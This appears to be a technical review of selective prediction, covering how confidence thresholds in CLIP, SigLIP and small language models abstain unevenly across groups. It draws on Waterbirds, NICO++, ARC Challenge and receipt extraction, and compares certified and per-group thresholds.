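A vision-language model converts an image and a caption into two vectors of the same length, and is trained to make them similar when the caption matches the image. To use the model as a classifier, a developer writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a waterbird". The model predicts the class whose caption vector is most similar to the image vector. The logit of a class is the similarity between its caption vector and the image vector, multiplied by a constant (100 in CLIP), plus a fixed offset in some models. A frozen model is used without further training for the task.

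The audit covers OpenAI's CLIP, a second CLIP trained on the LAION-2B image collection, and SigLIP, whose training loss treats each image-caption pair separately. The main set of captions names all 200 bird species in the dataset, and the audit pools the species logits into one logit for waterbirds and one for landbirds. With these captions, the three models label 84.5%, 86.7% and 93.8% of the test images correctly. With a second set that uses only the words "waterbird" and "landbird", accuracy drops to 70.6%, 61.6% and 81.4%.

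Setting the threshold takes no labels. For a target coverage of 80%, Sahoo and colleagues sort the 1,199 calibration images by confidence and put the threshold at the 960th. This controls how many images the system answers but doesn't guarantee any particular error rate. Because the calibration and test images have the same mix of groups, coverage on the test set was close to the target, between 79.7% and 81.9% with the species captions.

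In this audit, the worst group is the one with the highest selective risk at a given threshold, so different thresholds can have different worst groups.

### The average and the difference of two logits

Let ℓ₁ be the highest class logit and ℓ₂ the second highest. Their average μ measures how well the image matches the captions at all, and their difference δ is the logit gap. A whole family of scores combines the two:

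ℓ₁ − βℓ₂ = (1 − β)μ + ½(1 + β)δ.

The score depends only on the logit gap δ when β = 1. When β = 0, it is the maximum logit, μ + δ/2, which also depends on the average μ. Three photographs with invented logits illustrate the difference.

| Photograph | Two logits | Average | Logit gap | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gull at sea | 30 and 24 | 27 | 6 | 30 |
| Gull in a forest | 29 and 27 | 28 | 2 | 29 |
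| Gull at sea in fog | 26 and 22 | 24 | 4 | 26 |

If the system may answer only two of the images, it declines the gull in the forest when it ranks them by logit gap and the gull in fog when it ranks them by maximum logit. The forest raises the landbird logit, which shrinks the gap between the two logits but hardly affects their average. Fog weakens the match with both captions, so it mainly lowers the average.

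### How a group's rank determines its coverage

Sahoo and colleagues prove that the coverage gap is zero at every threshold if and only if the score is statistically independent of the group. Overall coverage is a weighted average of the group coverages, so it equals the smallest of them only if they are all equal. A group's coverage is the fraction of its scores above the threshold, so if the group coverages are equal at every threshold, the scores have the same distribution in every group. A score that depends on the group can still give equal coverage at one threshold.

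When the distributions differ, a single number for each group summarizes the consequences. Let A be the chance that a random member of the group has a higher score than a random input from outside it, with ties counting one half, and let π be the group's share of the data. A group's coverage deficit is overall coverage minus the group's own coverage. Averaged over all coverage levels from 0 to 100%, the deficit is

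(1 − π)(½ − A).

The ten photographs in the first section provide a check. Three of them, with confidences 0.91, 0.68 and 0.61, were waterbirds on land. Pairing each of these with each of the other seven gives 21 pairs. The waterbird on land has the higher confidence in 6 of them, so A = 6/21 = 0.29. The average deficit is 0.7 × (0.5 − 0.286) = 15 percentage points. The deficit is 37 points at 70% coverage but −10 points at 90% coverage, because the system then answers all three waterbirds on land. The average therefore doesn't determine the deficit at a given threshold.

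The direction of the ranking also matters, because a score can identify a group by ranking its images unusually high, which doesn't cause the model to answer too few of them. Across 108 combinations of score, model and captions on Waterbirds, the coverage gap at the 80% target had a rank correlation of 0.88 with how much the score lowered a group's ranking, and 0.61 with how well the score identified a group in either direction. On the second dataset, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.65. The formula makes some of this correlation unavoidable, and the combinations share models and images, so they amount to far fewer than 108 independent confirmations.

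### Results at the 80% target

The table gives the coverage gap in percentage points, the error rate for the worst group, and the error rate across all answers. The Waterbirds rows use the species captions. The groups in NICO++, the second dataset, are photographic contexts.

| Dataset and model | Logit gap: coverage gap | Worst group | All | Maximum logit: coverage gap | Worst group | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
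| Waterbirds, OpenAI CLIP | 13.3 | 28.1% | 9.8% | 4.2 | 26.1% | 12.2% |
| Waterbirds, LAION CLIP | 22.0 | 25.7% | 7.3% | 4.0 | 25.4% | 9.2% |
| Waterbirds, SigLIP | 15.6 | 5.3% | 1.5% | 6.2 | 7.1% | 3.0% |
| NICO++, OpenAI CLIP | 6.1 | 11.3% | 6.6% | 6.4 | 16.7% | 10.9% |
| NICO++, LAION CLIP | 7.3 | 8.8% | 5.2% | 4.7 | 15.4% | 9.3% |
| NICO++, SigLIP | 9.6 | 2.6% | 1.9% | 5.3 | 9.1% | 5.8% |

LAION CLIP answered 82% of the Waterbirds test set when it used the logit gap to decide which images to answer, but about 60% of the images in the least answered group. Using the maximum logit instead raised the lowest group answer rate to about 76%. It also raised the overall error rate by 1.5 to 2.3 points, which doubled the number of wrong answers for SigLIP.

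Switching to maximum logit did not clearly help or harm the worst Waterbirds group. The group's error rate changed by −2.0, −0.3 and +1.8 points in the three models, and all three confidence intervals include zero. Since no mix of the same groups can have a higher error rate than the worst group, maximum logit did not clearly protect against high error rates under group shift. It narrowed the gap between the worst group's error rate and the error rate in the test mix, mostly by raising the latter. It did protect coverage, which would fall much less than with the original score if the least answered group became common.

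For the worst group, the logit gap did clearly worse than the group-agnostic reference in five of the six pairings of model and caption set on Waterbirds, while maximum logit never did clearly worse.

A more accurate model doesn't necessarily answer more evenly across groups. A larger version of OpenAI's CLIP reached 95.0% accuracy on Waterbirds, but its coverage gap with the logit gap was 31.8 points, more than twice that of the smaller version. In the larger LAION model, the coverage gap fell from 22.0 to 9.1 points. Maximum logit also raised the worst group's error rate by 7.4 points in the larger OpenAI model.

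### A group that does worse as the model abstains more

With the two-word captions, the LAION CLIP models classify the worst group so badly that a stricter threshold raises that group's error rate.

| Target coverage | All answers, logit gap | Worst group, logit gap | Worst group, maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 37.2% | 73.0% | 68.9% |
| 80% | 36.2% | 76.7% | 68.2% |
| 70% | 34.7% | 78.6% | 67.2% |

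A user who watched only the overall error rate would see a modest improvement from a stricter threshold. The other two models show the same rise with the logit gap, from 57.2% to 60.8% in OpenAI's CLIP and from 51.2% to 52.7% in SigLIP. These rises agree with the one-half rule of Jones and colleagues, by which abstention tends to hurt groups that start below 50% accuracy. The rule does not predict the slight fall with maximum logit. That score can be high even when the two classes are nearly tied, so the rule's assumption of symmetric margins may not hold for it.

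With the species captions, LAION CLIP's worst-group error rate under the logit gap falls from 30.0% to 21.4% over the same three targets. The network and photographs are the same in both cases, so better captions alone made abstention help the worst group instead of harming it.

### The second dataset

NICO++ has photographs of 60 kinds of object in six contexts: autumn, dim light, grass, outdoors, rock and water. Sahoo and colleagues calibrated on 6,000 images and tested on 17,775, keeping every setting from Waterbirds.

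Maximum logit was a bad choice here. It raised the error rate by 5.4 to 6.6 points in the worst context and by 3.9 to 4.3 points overall. The coverage gap barely changed in OpenAI's CLIP and shrank by 2.6 and 4.3 points in the other two models. For SigLIP, errors among all answers tripled.

One likely reason is that the group information is in a different part of the score on each dataset. On Waterbirds, the difference between the logits predicted an image's group much better than their average did. On NICO++, the average predicted it slightly better, though the contrast was clear only for LAION CLIP. Dim light, for instance, may lower the average by weakening an image's match with every caption, as fog does in the invented example. Maximum logit includes the average, so it can't remove an imbalance that comes from the average.

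The groups in NICO++ are contexts shared by all the categories, so unlike in Waterbirds, a group isn't defined by a cue that points to the wrong label. The experiment shows that a fix for Waterbirds can fail on other groups, but not how maximum logit behaves on other datasets with a misleading cue.

### Comparing a score with random abstention

Anyone can equalize coverage by abstaining at random. To check whether a score does better than that, Sahoo and colleagues mix noise into the logit gap:

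noisy score = (1 − λ) × F(δ) + λ × U.

F(δ) is the fraction of calibration images with a logit gap of at most δ, and U is a random number between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, the ranking is the same as ranking by logit gap. At λ = 1, the system abstains at random, so every group has the same expected coverage, and the expected error rate equals the full-coverage rate, about 15.5% for OpenAI's CLIP on Waterbirds. The audit uses 11 values of λ and averages 20 random draws for each. A score is "noise-dominated" if some value of λ does at least as well on both the coverage gap and overall error, and strictly better on at least one.

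On Waterbirds, maximum logit passed for all three main models with both sets of captions. With the species captions, its error rate was 2.1 to 3.3 points lower than that of a noisy logit gap with the same coverage gap. On NICO++, it failed for OpenAI's CLIP. The table shows that the logit gap, even without added noise, had a smaller coverage gap (6.1 points against 6.4) and a lower error rate (6.6% against 10.9%). For the other two models, maximum logit was within 0.4 points of the noisy scores.

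The baseline is easy to beat, because a score only has to do better than the logit gap with some of its information discarded. Even so, comparing coverage gaps alone would have missed the problem. On NICO++, maximum logit roughly halved SigLIP's coverage gap, but a developer could have achieved nearly the same result with random numbers.

Another score in the audit, the logit gap averaged over the original image and four mirrored or cropped copies, lowered both the overall and the worst-group error rates in all six rows of the table. For LAION CLIP on Waterbirds, the worst-group error rate fell from 25.7% to 21.9%. The coverage gap did not shrink along with the error rates, and for SigLIP on Waterbirds it grew from 15.6 to 18.2 points.

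### Swapping the backgrounds

Matched birds tend to get higher confidence than mismatched birds even among images the models get right. In a random pair of these images, one matched and one mismatched, the matched one has the larger logit gap 67% to 72% of the time. This is some evidence against the explanation that mismatched birds get low confidence simply because they are harder to recognize.

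For a more direct test, Sahoo and colleagues made 23,176 new composites, four for each bird, keeping the bird's position and size fixed. They compared how much the logit gap changed when a bird moved to the other type of background, such as from sea to forest, with how much it changed when the new background was of the same type. The same-type swap is the control, because any new scene changes the logits somewhat, and so do the traces of cutting and pasting.

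| Model, species captions | Change with other type ÷ change with same type | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 1.67 | 1.63 to 1.72 |
| LAION CLIP | 1.56 | 1.52 to 1.60 |
| SigLIP | 1.39 | 1.35 to 1.43 |

An effect counted as clear if the whole interval lay above 1.5. SigLIP met this criterion with the two-word captions but not with the species captions. Its ratio with the species captions is still well above 1, so the type of background does affect its confidence, but less. The average of the two logits barely varied with the type of background, with ratios between 1.04 and 1.09.

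Moving a mismatched bird to its usual type of background also raised accuracy in every model and group, and moving a matched bird to the other type lowered it. The background is therefore a cause of both the errors and the missing answers on these composites. It is less certain how far this extends to natural photographs, because a duck in a forest may also differ from a duck on a lake in posture and lighting.

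### Limits of the frozen-model audit

The paper is a preprint with two main datasets. Beyond its three main models, it tests two larger ones and several variations of the captions. The main pattern held in these additional tests, where maximum logit had the smaller coverage gap in all 30 variants on Waterbirds. But because the audit trained no models, it can't show how much the gap varies between training runs, or whether group DRO would shrink it. The intervals reflect the choice of test images and are not corrected for the number of comparisons.

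The researchers disclose that they ran the Waterbirds test split once while checking their software, before finalizing their settings, and that they changed nothing as a result. That run used a different list of scene descriptions. The list affects only an experimental score of their own, which brought no consistent gain, so the comparison between the logit gap and maximum logit doesn't depend on it.

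The audit also did not test any threshold on a different mix of groups.

### The same imbalance in text systems

*One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) describes a similar experiment with language in place of background. Yao, Zhou and colleagues sent 1,000 voice-assistant requests, each in 51 languages, to commercial classifiers from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity. The classifiers return a probability for each possible intent, and the system acts automatically if the highest is at least 0.9. In one example, OpenAI's model recognized a request for the time in English, Swahili and Javanese, with probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30, so only the English speaker would have got an automatic answer.

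Overall, that model answered 59% of the English requests, 36% of the Swahili and 27% of the Javanese ones. Lower accuracy outside English explains only part of the difference. Among requests that a classifier got right in both English and the other language, it answered the English version more often, by 8.6 to 11.7 points on average. Machine-translating the requests into English reduced this gap to 0.8 to 1.4 points. As with the swapped backgrounds, changing the form of the input but not its meaning changed which requests were answered.

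Refusals can create the same imbalance without a numerical threshold. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) asked language models to infer the race of North Carolina voters from their names and compared the answers with the voters' own reports. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled about half of the voters and was right on 89.3% of those. It gave no usable label for 75.0% of Black voters, 67.5% of White voters and 18.2% of Hispanic voters. It was right on 67.2% of the Black voters it did label, or only 16.8% of all Black voters in the sample. A tool that looks up surnames in census data and labels nearly everyone was right on a similar share of Black voters, 16.7%.

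*Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examines models that predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. At 80% coverage, abstention rates differed little by gender, ranging from 19% to 22% for girls, boys and students of unspecified gender. The rate rose with age, from 15–18% in the younger school years to 22–29% in the older ones. The paper doesn't regard this as unfair because no group is deferred more than its difficulty warrants.

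Conformal prediction has a related problem, though it defines coverage differently. Sharma and Dutta (2026) audited CLIP and SigLIP in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* The output sets contained the true label for about 86% of a collection of sketches, but almost never for sketches in the worst class.

### Equal coverage or equal error

A system can have a low error rate in the worst group while refusing to answer most of that group's images, so the error rate alone can be misleading. On Waterbirds, SigLIP with the logit gap and a 70% target had a worst-group error rate of only 3.5%, but it answered just under half of the images in its least answered group.

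Equal coverage across groups is a weak test of a model's abstentions, because declining inputs at random also achieves it. It can also conflict with a perfect confidence score, one that ranks every right answer above every wrong one. Suppose a classifier with such a score is right on 60% of one group and 95% of another, equally large group. It can answer exactly the inputs it gets right, for an overall coverage of 77.5% with no errors. Equal coverage at the same overall level would require it to answer 77.5% of each group. In the weaker group, 17.5 of every 77.5 answers, or about 23%, would then be wrong, and in the stronger group the classifier would decline some inputs it would have gotten right.

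Holding every group to the same error limit therefore tends to leave the harder groups with fewer answers. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) acknowledges this of its own method and recommends monitoring both rates. The loss can be severe when each group has little calibration data. In one test in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026), certified coverage fell from 62% to 2% once the threshold had to satisfy the hardest group. When Yao and colleagues fitted each language's threshold to 5% error, coverage was still 17 to 19 points higher for English than for the average language.

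An error guarantee meant to hold under any mix of groups requires an error limit in every group, so that limit has to come first. But any report should also give coverage by group next to the error rates. The part of a coverage gap that most needs explaining is the difference in how often the model's correct answers are accepted, though some of that difference can be legitimate. Yao and colleagues point out that a model that is less accurate in a language should be less confident in it.

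Answering for the same share of each group also doesn't by itself make the answers representative within a group. Claude Haiku answered "unknown" disproportionately often for older Black voters. Among the voters it did label, it overstated the age difference between White and Black voters by 6.0 years, when the true difference was 4.3 years. Pipal and colleagues attribute 4.4 years of that error to which voters the model left out.

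The importance of a coverage gap depends on what happens to the people who get no answer. *Unequal Uncertainty* warns of a two-track process in lending, in which some groups get fast, consistent decisions with AI assistance and others get unaided human judgment. In medicine, referral to a person may be the better track. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) found that a softmax threshold at 90% coverage deferred 48.3% of the rarer class in a set of chest X-rays. If that class is the disease, a hospital may want a doctor to see that many of the cases.

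However, the doctor's accuracy may suffer. In the same study, 226 people each sorted 150 images of galaxies that a model had deferred. Those whose images came mostly from one class made more mistakes on that class, whichever it was. Exploratory analyses suggest that they expected a more even mix and began to doubt their correct answers. The participants were not experts and the images were not medical, but the result casts doubt on the usual assumption that a reviewer is equally reliable regardless of which images the system defers.

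## Tests of certified thresholds and of thresholds set for each group

Only a few studies have set a threshold to meet an error limit and then measured how often the limit held. In the most direct test of group shift, one language model exceeded a 10% error limit in almost half of the trials once hard questions became more common. Separate thresholds for each group can prevent this, but only if the system knows each input's group, each group has enough calibration data, and the distribution within each group stays the same. In Waterbirds, the system doesn't know each input's group, and there is barely enough calibration data to cover every group.

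### A 10% limit and a harder mix of questions

In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues tested three small language models on ARC Challenge, a set of 1,172 multiple-choice science questions. They set a 10% limit on the error rate among answered questions and allowed a 5% chance of exceeding it. In each of 500 trials, they split the questions in half, chose a threshold on one half and counted errors on the other.

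The groups were the easy, medium and hard thirds of the questions, ranked by the model's confidence. The calibration data had equal shares of each group, while the test data were shifted to 50% hard, 33% medium and 17% easy.

| Model | Trials over 10%, same mix | Trials over 10%, harder mix | Average error rate, harder mix | Trials over 10%, harder mix, one threshold per third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
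| Qwen3-4B | 11% | 47% | 9.9% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9% | 32% | 8.6% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 15% | 5.1% | 11% |

In 47% of trials, the overall error rate among all answered questions in the harder mix exceeded 10%. The paper's introduction describes the 47% as violations of the per-group limit, but the paper defines the violation rate using the overall error. Many of these failures were narrow, since the average error rate was 9.9%. With the same kind of single threshold, the error rate in the worst third exceeded 10% more often, in 70% to 96% of trials, depending on the model and the mix.

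Even without a shift, the models exceeded the limit more often than the guaranteed 5% of the time. Part of the excess is measurement noise. The guarantee covers the true error rate, but each trial measures it on only about 500 answers for Qwen3-4B. A threshold that barely passes the test makes 38 errors in 498 calibration answers, and by chance its error rate would exceed 10% on an equally large test set about 7% of the time. The method also tries 100 candidate thresholds and keeps the loosest one that passes, without correcting for multiple tests.

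Sorting questions by the model's own confidence makes the shift somewhat artificial, because "harder" then just means "less confident". Salem and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment using a different model's confidence to measure difficulty. A single threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of trials, compared with 2% to 7% for separate thresholds.

### Thresholds for a hierarchy of groups

Setting thresholds separately creates two problems. Each threshold has its own chance of failing, and some groups are too small to calibrate. Salem and colleagues address both with a tree of groups:

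1. Put all questions at the root, subjects on the branches, and the easy, medium and hard questions within each subject on the leaves. Drop groups with fewer than 30 calibration questions.
2. Divide the allowed 5% chance of failure by the number of groups in the tree. This is the Bonferroni correction.
3. For each leaf, choose the loosest threshold whose upper bound on the error rate is at most 10%. If no threshold passes, the leaf gets none.
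4. Remove the calibration questions that the leaves answer, and set the parent's threshold on the rest. Continue up to the root.
5. For a new question, try the most specific group that has a threshold. If the model isn't confident enough there, try the parent, and so on. Abstain if every threshold rejects the question.

The upper bound in step 3 is the Clopper–Pearson binomial bound, which Geifman and El-Yaniv also use. For k errors in n answers and a failure probability δ, it is the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. Three errors in 100 answers give a bound of 7.6% at δ = 5%. ARC Challenge has one subject, so its tree has five groups (the root, a subject group with the same questions, and three leaves). Each group gets δ = 1%, which raises the bound for the same three errors to 9.7%.

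Step 4 matters because the questions that reach a parent are harder than average, so a threshold calibrated on the parent's whole group would be too lenient for them.

This fallback brings back some of the risk from group shift. The error rate at a leaf's threshold stays the same when the proportions of the leaves change, but a parent's threshold applies to questions left over from several leaves. If hard questions become more common, they make up more of these leftovers, and the error rate at the parent can rise above its limit.

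### The gain and the price

The main results for the hierarchy come from random splits without a group shift.

| Model | Trials over 10%: single threshold | Trials over 10%: hierarchy | Coverage: single threshold | Coverage: hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11.0% | 0% | 84.9% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0% | 0% | 69.5% | 47.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9.4% | 3.0% | 29.4% | 8.4% |

Zero failures in 500 trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6%. That figure applies only to new splits of these 1,172 questions.

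Coverage fell by 37 percentage points for Qwen3-4B and 22 for Llama-3.1-8B. For Qwen3-4B, about 11 points of the drop came from the Bonferroni correction, and Salem and colleagues attribute the rest to calibrating parents on the harder leftovers. The average error rate fell from 7.0% to 1.8%, far below the limit, so the system was declining many questions it could have answered without exceeding it.

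A stricter single threshold would have worked about as well as the hierarchy. When Salem and colleagues set a single threshold to match the hierarchy's coverage, the error rate in the worst third exceeded 10% about equally often with both methods, in 1.0% of trials for each with Qwen3-4B. The only noticeable difference was with Gemma-3-4B under the harder mix, where the error rate exceeded 10% in 8.6% of trials with the single threshold and 5.4% with the hierarchy. Setting that single threshold required knowing the hierarchy's coverage, so the hierarchy is still useful in practice because it finds a safe operating point automatically.

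This comparison probably overstates how well the single threshold works. Each third covers a range of the model's own confidence, so a stricter threshold makes the model skip the hard questions. On datasets such as CelebA, the model makes confident mistakes on the worst group, and a stricter threshold can raise that group's error rate.

The method worked poorly on MMLU-Pro, a harder set of exam questions with ten choices each. Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B get more than 56% of these questions wrong, and with the method they answered essentially none. Llama-3.1-8B answered about 2.7% with the hierarchy and 9.1% with a single threshold. Even with the hierarchy, its worst group exceeded the 10% limit by 1.4 points. The Bonferroni correction matters more here because the tree has many more groups. Removing it raised the failure rate from 0.6% to 14.0%, though coverage was below 2%.

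### The proved variant and the deployed one

Salem and colleagues' strongest guarantee applies to a variant that calibrates each level of the tree on separate data. All their main results, however, come from a variant that uses the same data at every level. Reusing the data leaves more for each threshold, but the leaves' thresholds then determine which of the same calibration questions reach the parent, so the parent's calibration data are no longer a fair sample.

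The guarantee for the deployed variant includes an extra failure probability, which is the chance that adding the new question to the calibration data would change the decision to answer it. The measured chance averaged less than 1% but reached 34% in the worst case on ARC Challenge, where a 95% confidence guarantee would mean little. Over 200 random splits, failures did not differ significantly between the variants, and using separate data reduced coverage by 0.6 to 5.5 points.

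The proofs also do not seem to account for the search over 100 candidate thresholds. Dividing the failure probability by the number of candidates, as Yu and Liu do, would correct for it. Testing the candidates from strictest to loosest and stopping at the first failure would also work.

### How many answers a rare group needs

Waterbirds shows how quickly separate thresholds run out of data. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 training images by Sagawa and colleagues' count. If a network answered 56 new images from this group without an error, the 95% upper bound on its error rate would be

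1 − 0.05^(1/56) = 5.2%.

A group of this size is therefore too small to certify a 5% limit, even with no errors. Certification requires at least 59 answers, the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ is at most 0.05. The 56 images couldn't be used for certification anyway, because the network has already trained on them.

Each error raises the requirement. The second column of the table is for one group with 95% confidence. The third is for four groups that must all meet the 5% limit with 95% confidence overall, so each group is allowed a 1.25% probability of failure. Both columns assume that the threshold was fixed in advance.

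| Errors | Answers needed, one group | Answers needed in each of four groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 86 |
| 1 | 93 | 125 |
| 2 | 124 | 160 |
| 3 | 153 | 192 |

The official validation set has 133 images of waterbirds on land. To certify all four groups, the network would have to answer at least 125 of these with at most one error.

A good classifier can also fail the test by chance. If its true error rate in the group is 2%, it has only a 30% chance of getting all 59 answers right. If the test uses 234 answers and allows up to six errors, the chance of passing rises to about 80%.

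Finding 59 waterbirds on land in a random sample with the training proportions takes about 5,050 labeled images, more than the whole Waterbirds training set. Abstentions increase this number, because only answered images count toward the 59. If the network answers only half of the waterbirds on land, the sample must contain about 10,100 labeled images.

### When separate thresholds pay

Separate thresholds divide the calibration data among the groups, so they are worthwhile only if the groups differ enough. Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, studied this with 13,859 values that Claude Sonnet 5 had extracted from the text of 800 receipts. The model got 49.0% of the values right. A system either accepted each value or sent it to a person for review, with a 10% limit on errors among accepted values. The table compares four kinds of guarantee over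 40 random splits of the receipts.

| Guarantee | Coverage | Error rate | Splits over 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate at most 10% on average over splits | 31.8% | 9.6% | 47.5% |
| Each group at most 10% with 90% confidence, if errors are independent | 17.1% | 6.8% | 3% |
| The same, corrected for related errors on one receipt | 14.0% | 5.1% | 0% |
| Average error rate per receipt at most 10%, with 90% confidence in each group | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0% |

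The first row uses a more powerful confidence score than the others, so the drop in coverage isn't due only to the stricter guarantees. The 47.5% in that row doesn't violate its guarantee, which applies only to the average. For Qwen3-4B on ARC Challenge, a similar figure, 47%, did violate a guarantee, because the limit was supposed to hold with 95% confidence.

Errors on the same receipt tend to occur together, so 1,000 values provide about as much evidence as 500 independent ones. The guarantee in the last row accounts for this by treating each receipt as one observation, but it certified nothing in 19 of the 40 splits. Errors could also occur together across several X-rays of one patient. When Gurram used the same data to train a confidence score and choose its threshold, the error rate was 12.7%, and 95% of splits exceeded the limit.

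To test separate thresholds, Gurram divided the values into thirds by how clearly each could be traced to a single place in the document. A value that matches four places equally well scores a quarter as high as a value that matches only one.

| Data and confidence score | Coverage with one threshold | Coverage with separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Receipts, simple score, 90% confidence | 9.1% | 17.1% |
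| Receipts, learned score, average guarantee | 31.8% | 30.7%, with an error rate of 10.3% |
| Forms, simple score, 90% confidence | 28.0% | 14.9% |

Separate thresholds helped on the receipts, where the model was often wrong and the simple score didn't make full use of the group information. They didn't help with the learned score, which already used that information, or on the forms, where the model was right more often and one threshold worked well. The gain on receipts also depended on the model. When Claude Haiku 4.5 or Qwen2.5-14B extracted the values from the same collection, certified coverage was at most 0.5% for every grouping.

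A simplified example shows why a single threshold sometimes works better than separate thresholds for each group. Suppose one group has an error rate of 5%, another has 30%, and the confidence score carries no information.

- If the first group makes up 80% of the inputs, the overall error rate is 10%. One threshold can accept everything, but separate 10% limits accept only the first group, for a coverage of 80%.
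- If the groups are equally large, the overall error rate is 17.5%. One threshold accepts nothing, while separate limits accept half of the inputs.

The first case contradicts the paper's proposition that separate thresholds never lose coverage when the score is uninformative within groups, so the measurements are better evidence than the formal argument. The case also shows that higher coverage can come with greater risk under group shift. If all inputs came from the second group, the single threshold would accept everything at an error rate of 30%. Gurram did not test such a change in group proportions.

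### Abstention over overlapping groups

Groups often overlap. A patient can be over 65, female and from a rural hospital, and each of these may matter. A separate group for every combination of ten yes-or-no characteristics would mean 1,024 groups, most with very little data.

For problems with two classes, Casacuberta and Kanade (2025), in *Selective omniprediction and fair abstention*, train one model to predict the probability p of a positive label. They then use p and the penalties for mistakes and abstentions to decide whether to answer. Suppose the penalty is 5 for a missed disease, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for an abstention. The average penalty is then 5p for predicting "healthy" and 1 − p for predicting "ill", so abstaining is best when p is between 0.1 and 0.5. If the penalties change, the system can calculate a new range without retraining the model.

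The choice is only as good as the probabilities, so the model has to satisfy two conditions. It must be calibrated overall, so that among inputs with p = 0.3, about 30% are positive. It must also be multiaccurate, which means that for every group g on a list,

|average of g(x) × (y − p(x))| ≤ ε,

where g(x) is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, y is the correct label (1 or 0), and ε is a small tolerance. An input can belong to any number of groups.

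Casacuberta and Kanade use such a model to build a selective classifier that is accurate when it answers. In every listed group, it abstains at most slightly more often than the best selective classifier from a chosen class. Each classifier in that class combines two rules, one that never gives a false positive and one that never gives a false negative, and answers only where they agree. The paper is mainly theoretical, and its experiments use synthetic data.

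The tolerance ε protects rare groups only weakly, because it limits an average over the whole population. With ε = 0.005, the predictions for a group that makes up 1% of the population could be off by 50 percentage points on average. A stronger condition, multicalibration, requires the probabilities to be correct within each group at every level of p. If the groups don't overlap, the probabilities stay correct in any mix of them, so Chow's rule still makes the right choice after a group shift. But training for multicalibration takes many more calls to the underlying learning algorithm. The number grows as 1/ε⁶ instead of 1/ε², so ε = 0.1 requires on the order of a million calls instead of a hundred.

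Both conditions require groups that the system can identify from the input alone. "Birds on land" qualifies, but "waterbirds on land" doesn't, because it depends on the label.

### Groups that change internally

When group proportions change, thresholds set separately for each group stay valid only if the distribution within each group stays the same. Sharma and Dutta studied what happens when it changes by calibrating three image-text models on ImageNet photographs and testing them on sketches of the same 1,000 classes. Their systems output a set of possible labels instead of one answer. The main method adds labels, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reaches a threshold, which they set so that 90% of the sets would contain the true label.

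On the sketches, prediction-set coverage was below 70% in 10% to 12% of classes, and in the worst class no set contained the true label. With 50 sketches per class, coverage would almost never fall below 70% by chance if the true rate were 90%. A failure in one class barely changes the average of about 86% because each class makes up only 0.1% of the images.

| Thresholds for CLIP | Average prediction-set coverage | Worst class | Average labels per set |
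|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold from photographs | 86.2% | 0% | 26.7 |
| One per class, from photographs | 87.3% | 0% | 45.3 |
| One per class, from labeled sketches | 91.1% | 75% | 39.2 |

Setting a separate threshold for each class using photographs raised worst-class coverage from about 20% to between 52% and 55% when the test images were also photographs. It didn't help on sketches, because different classes were hard to recognize there. The thresholds that classes needed on photographs had a rank correlation of only 0.09 to 0.20 with the thresholds they needed on sketches.

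Labeled sketches solve much of the problem, but every class needs enough of them. With n labeled examples, the threshold is the ⌈0.9(n + 1)⌉-th smallest score. For n = 5, this would be the sixth smallest of five scores, which doesn't exist, so every set has to include all 1,000 labels. With 15 labeled sketches per class (15,000 in total), worst-class coverage was still only 50% to 55%.

Abstaining on images whose prediction sets contained more than five labels raised average prediction-set coverage to between 88% and 90% on the 47% to 74% of images that remained. Sharma and Dutta describe this as avoiding the hard classes rather than covering them.

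A language model's groups can change internally even if the questions stay the same. When Salem and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to reason step by step but kept the threshold from the original prompt, its error rate rose from 7.3% to 20.3%. Recalibrating the threshold on answers to the new prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. The same change of prompt lowered the error rates of the other two models, so it is hard to predict without new labels whether a new prompt will raise or lower the error rate.

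Unlabeled data can't fully replace those labels. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that no method without labels can find the right threshold for every class under an unrestricted shift. For example, two new populations can contain the same images but have the labels of two classes swapped. A method without labels can't tell these populations apart, even though each class may need a different threshold in each one.

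### When the group is unknown at test time

The hierarchy on ARC Challenge could assign each new question to a third because the thirds were based on the model's confidence. In Waterbirds, the group includes the correct label, so identifying an image's group would already give its label and make the classifier unnecessary.

Defining groups by the predicted label instead of the true one doesn't solve this. Suppose a system sets a separate threshold for birds on land that the network labels "landbird". At that threshold, it accepts the label for 90% of landbirds on land and, wrongly, for 30% of waterbirds on land. With the training proportions of these two kinds of image, 0.5% of the accepted answers are wrong. With the test proportions, 8.7% are wrong, although the network behaves the same on each kind of image. The error rate rises because the new group mixes two of the original groups, and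 waterbirds make up a larger share of that mix in the test set.

Setting thresholds by guessed group can be worse than ignoring groups. Sharma and Dutta used the models' predictions as labels for the sketches and set a threshold for each predicted class. Average prediction-set coverage fell from about 86% to between 61% and 71%, and the share of classes with coverage below 70% rose from about a tenth to between 36% and 57%. The predictions were wrong mostly for the classes that needed the largest corrections.

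The method in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) doesn't require predefined groups. It is designed to be similarly reliable across different kinds of input, but it guarantees only average reliability over the new population, so a rare group could still have a high error rate.

A system that can't identify groups at test time can still use a single threshold that meets the error limit in every group, because only the calibration examples need group labels. But if the hardest group has too many confident mistakes or too few calibration examples, no threshold will pass and the system can't answer anything.
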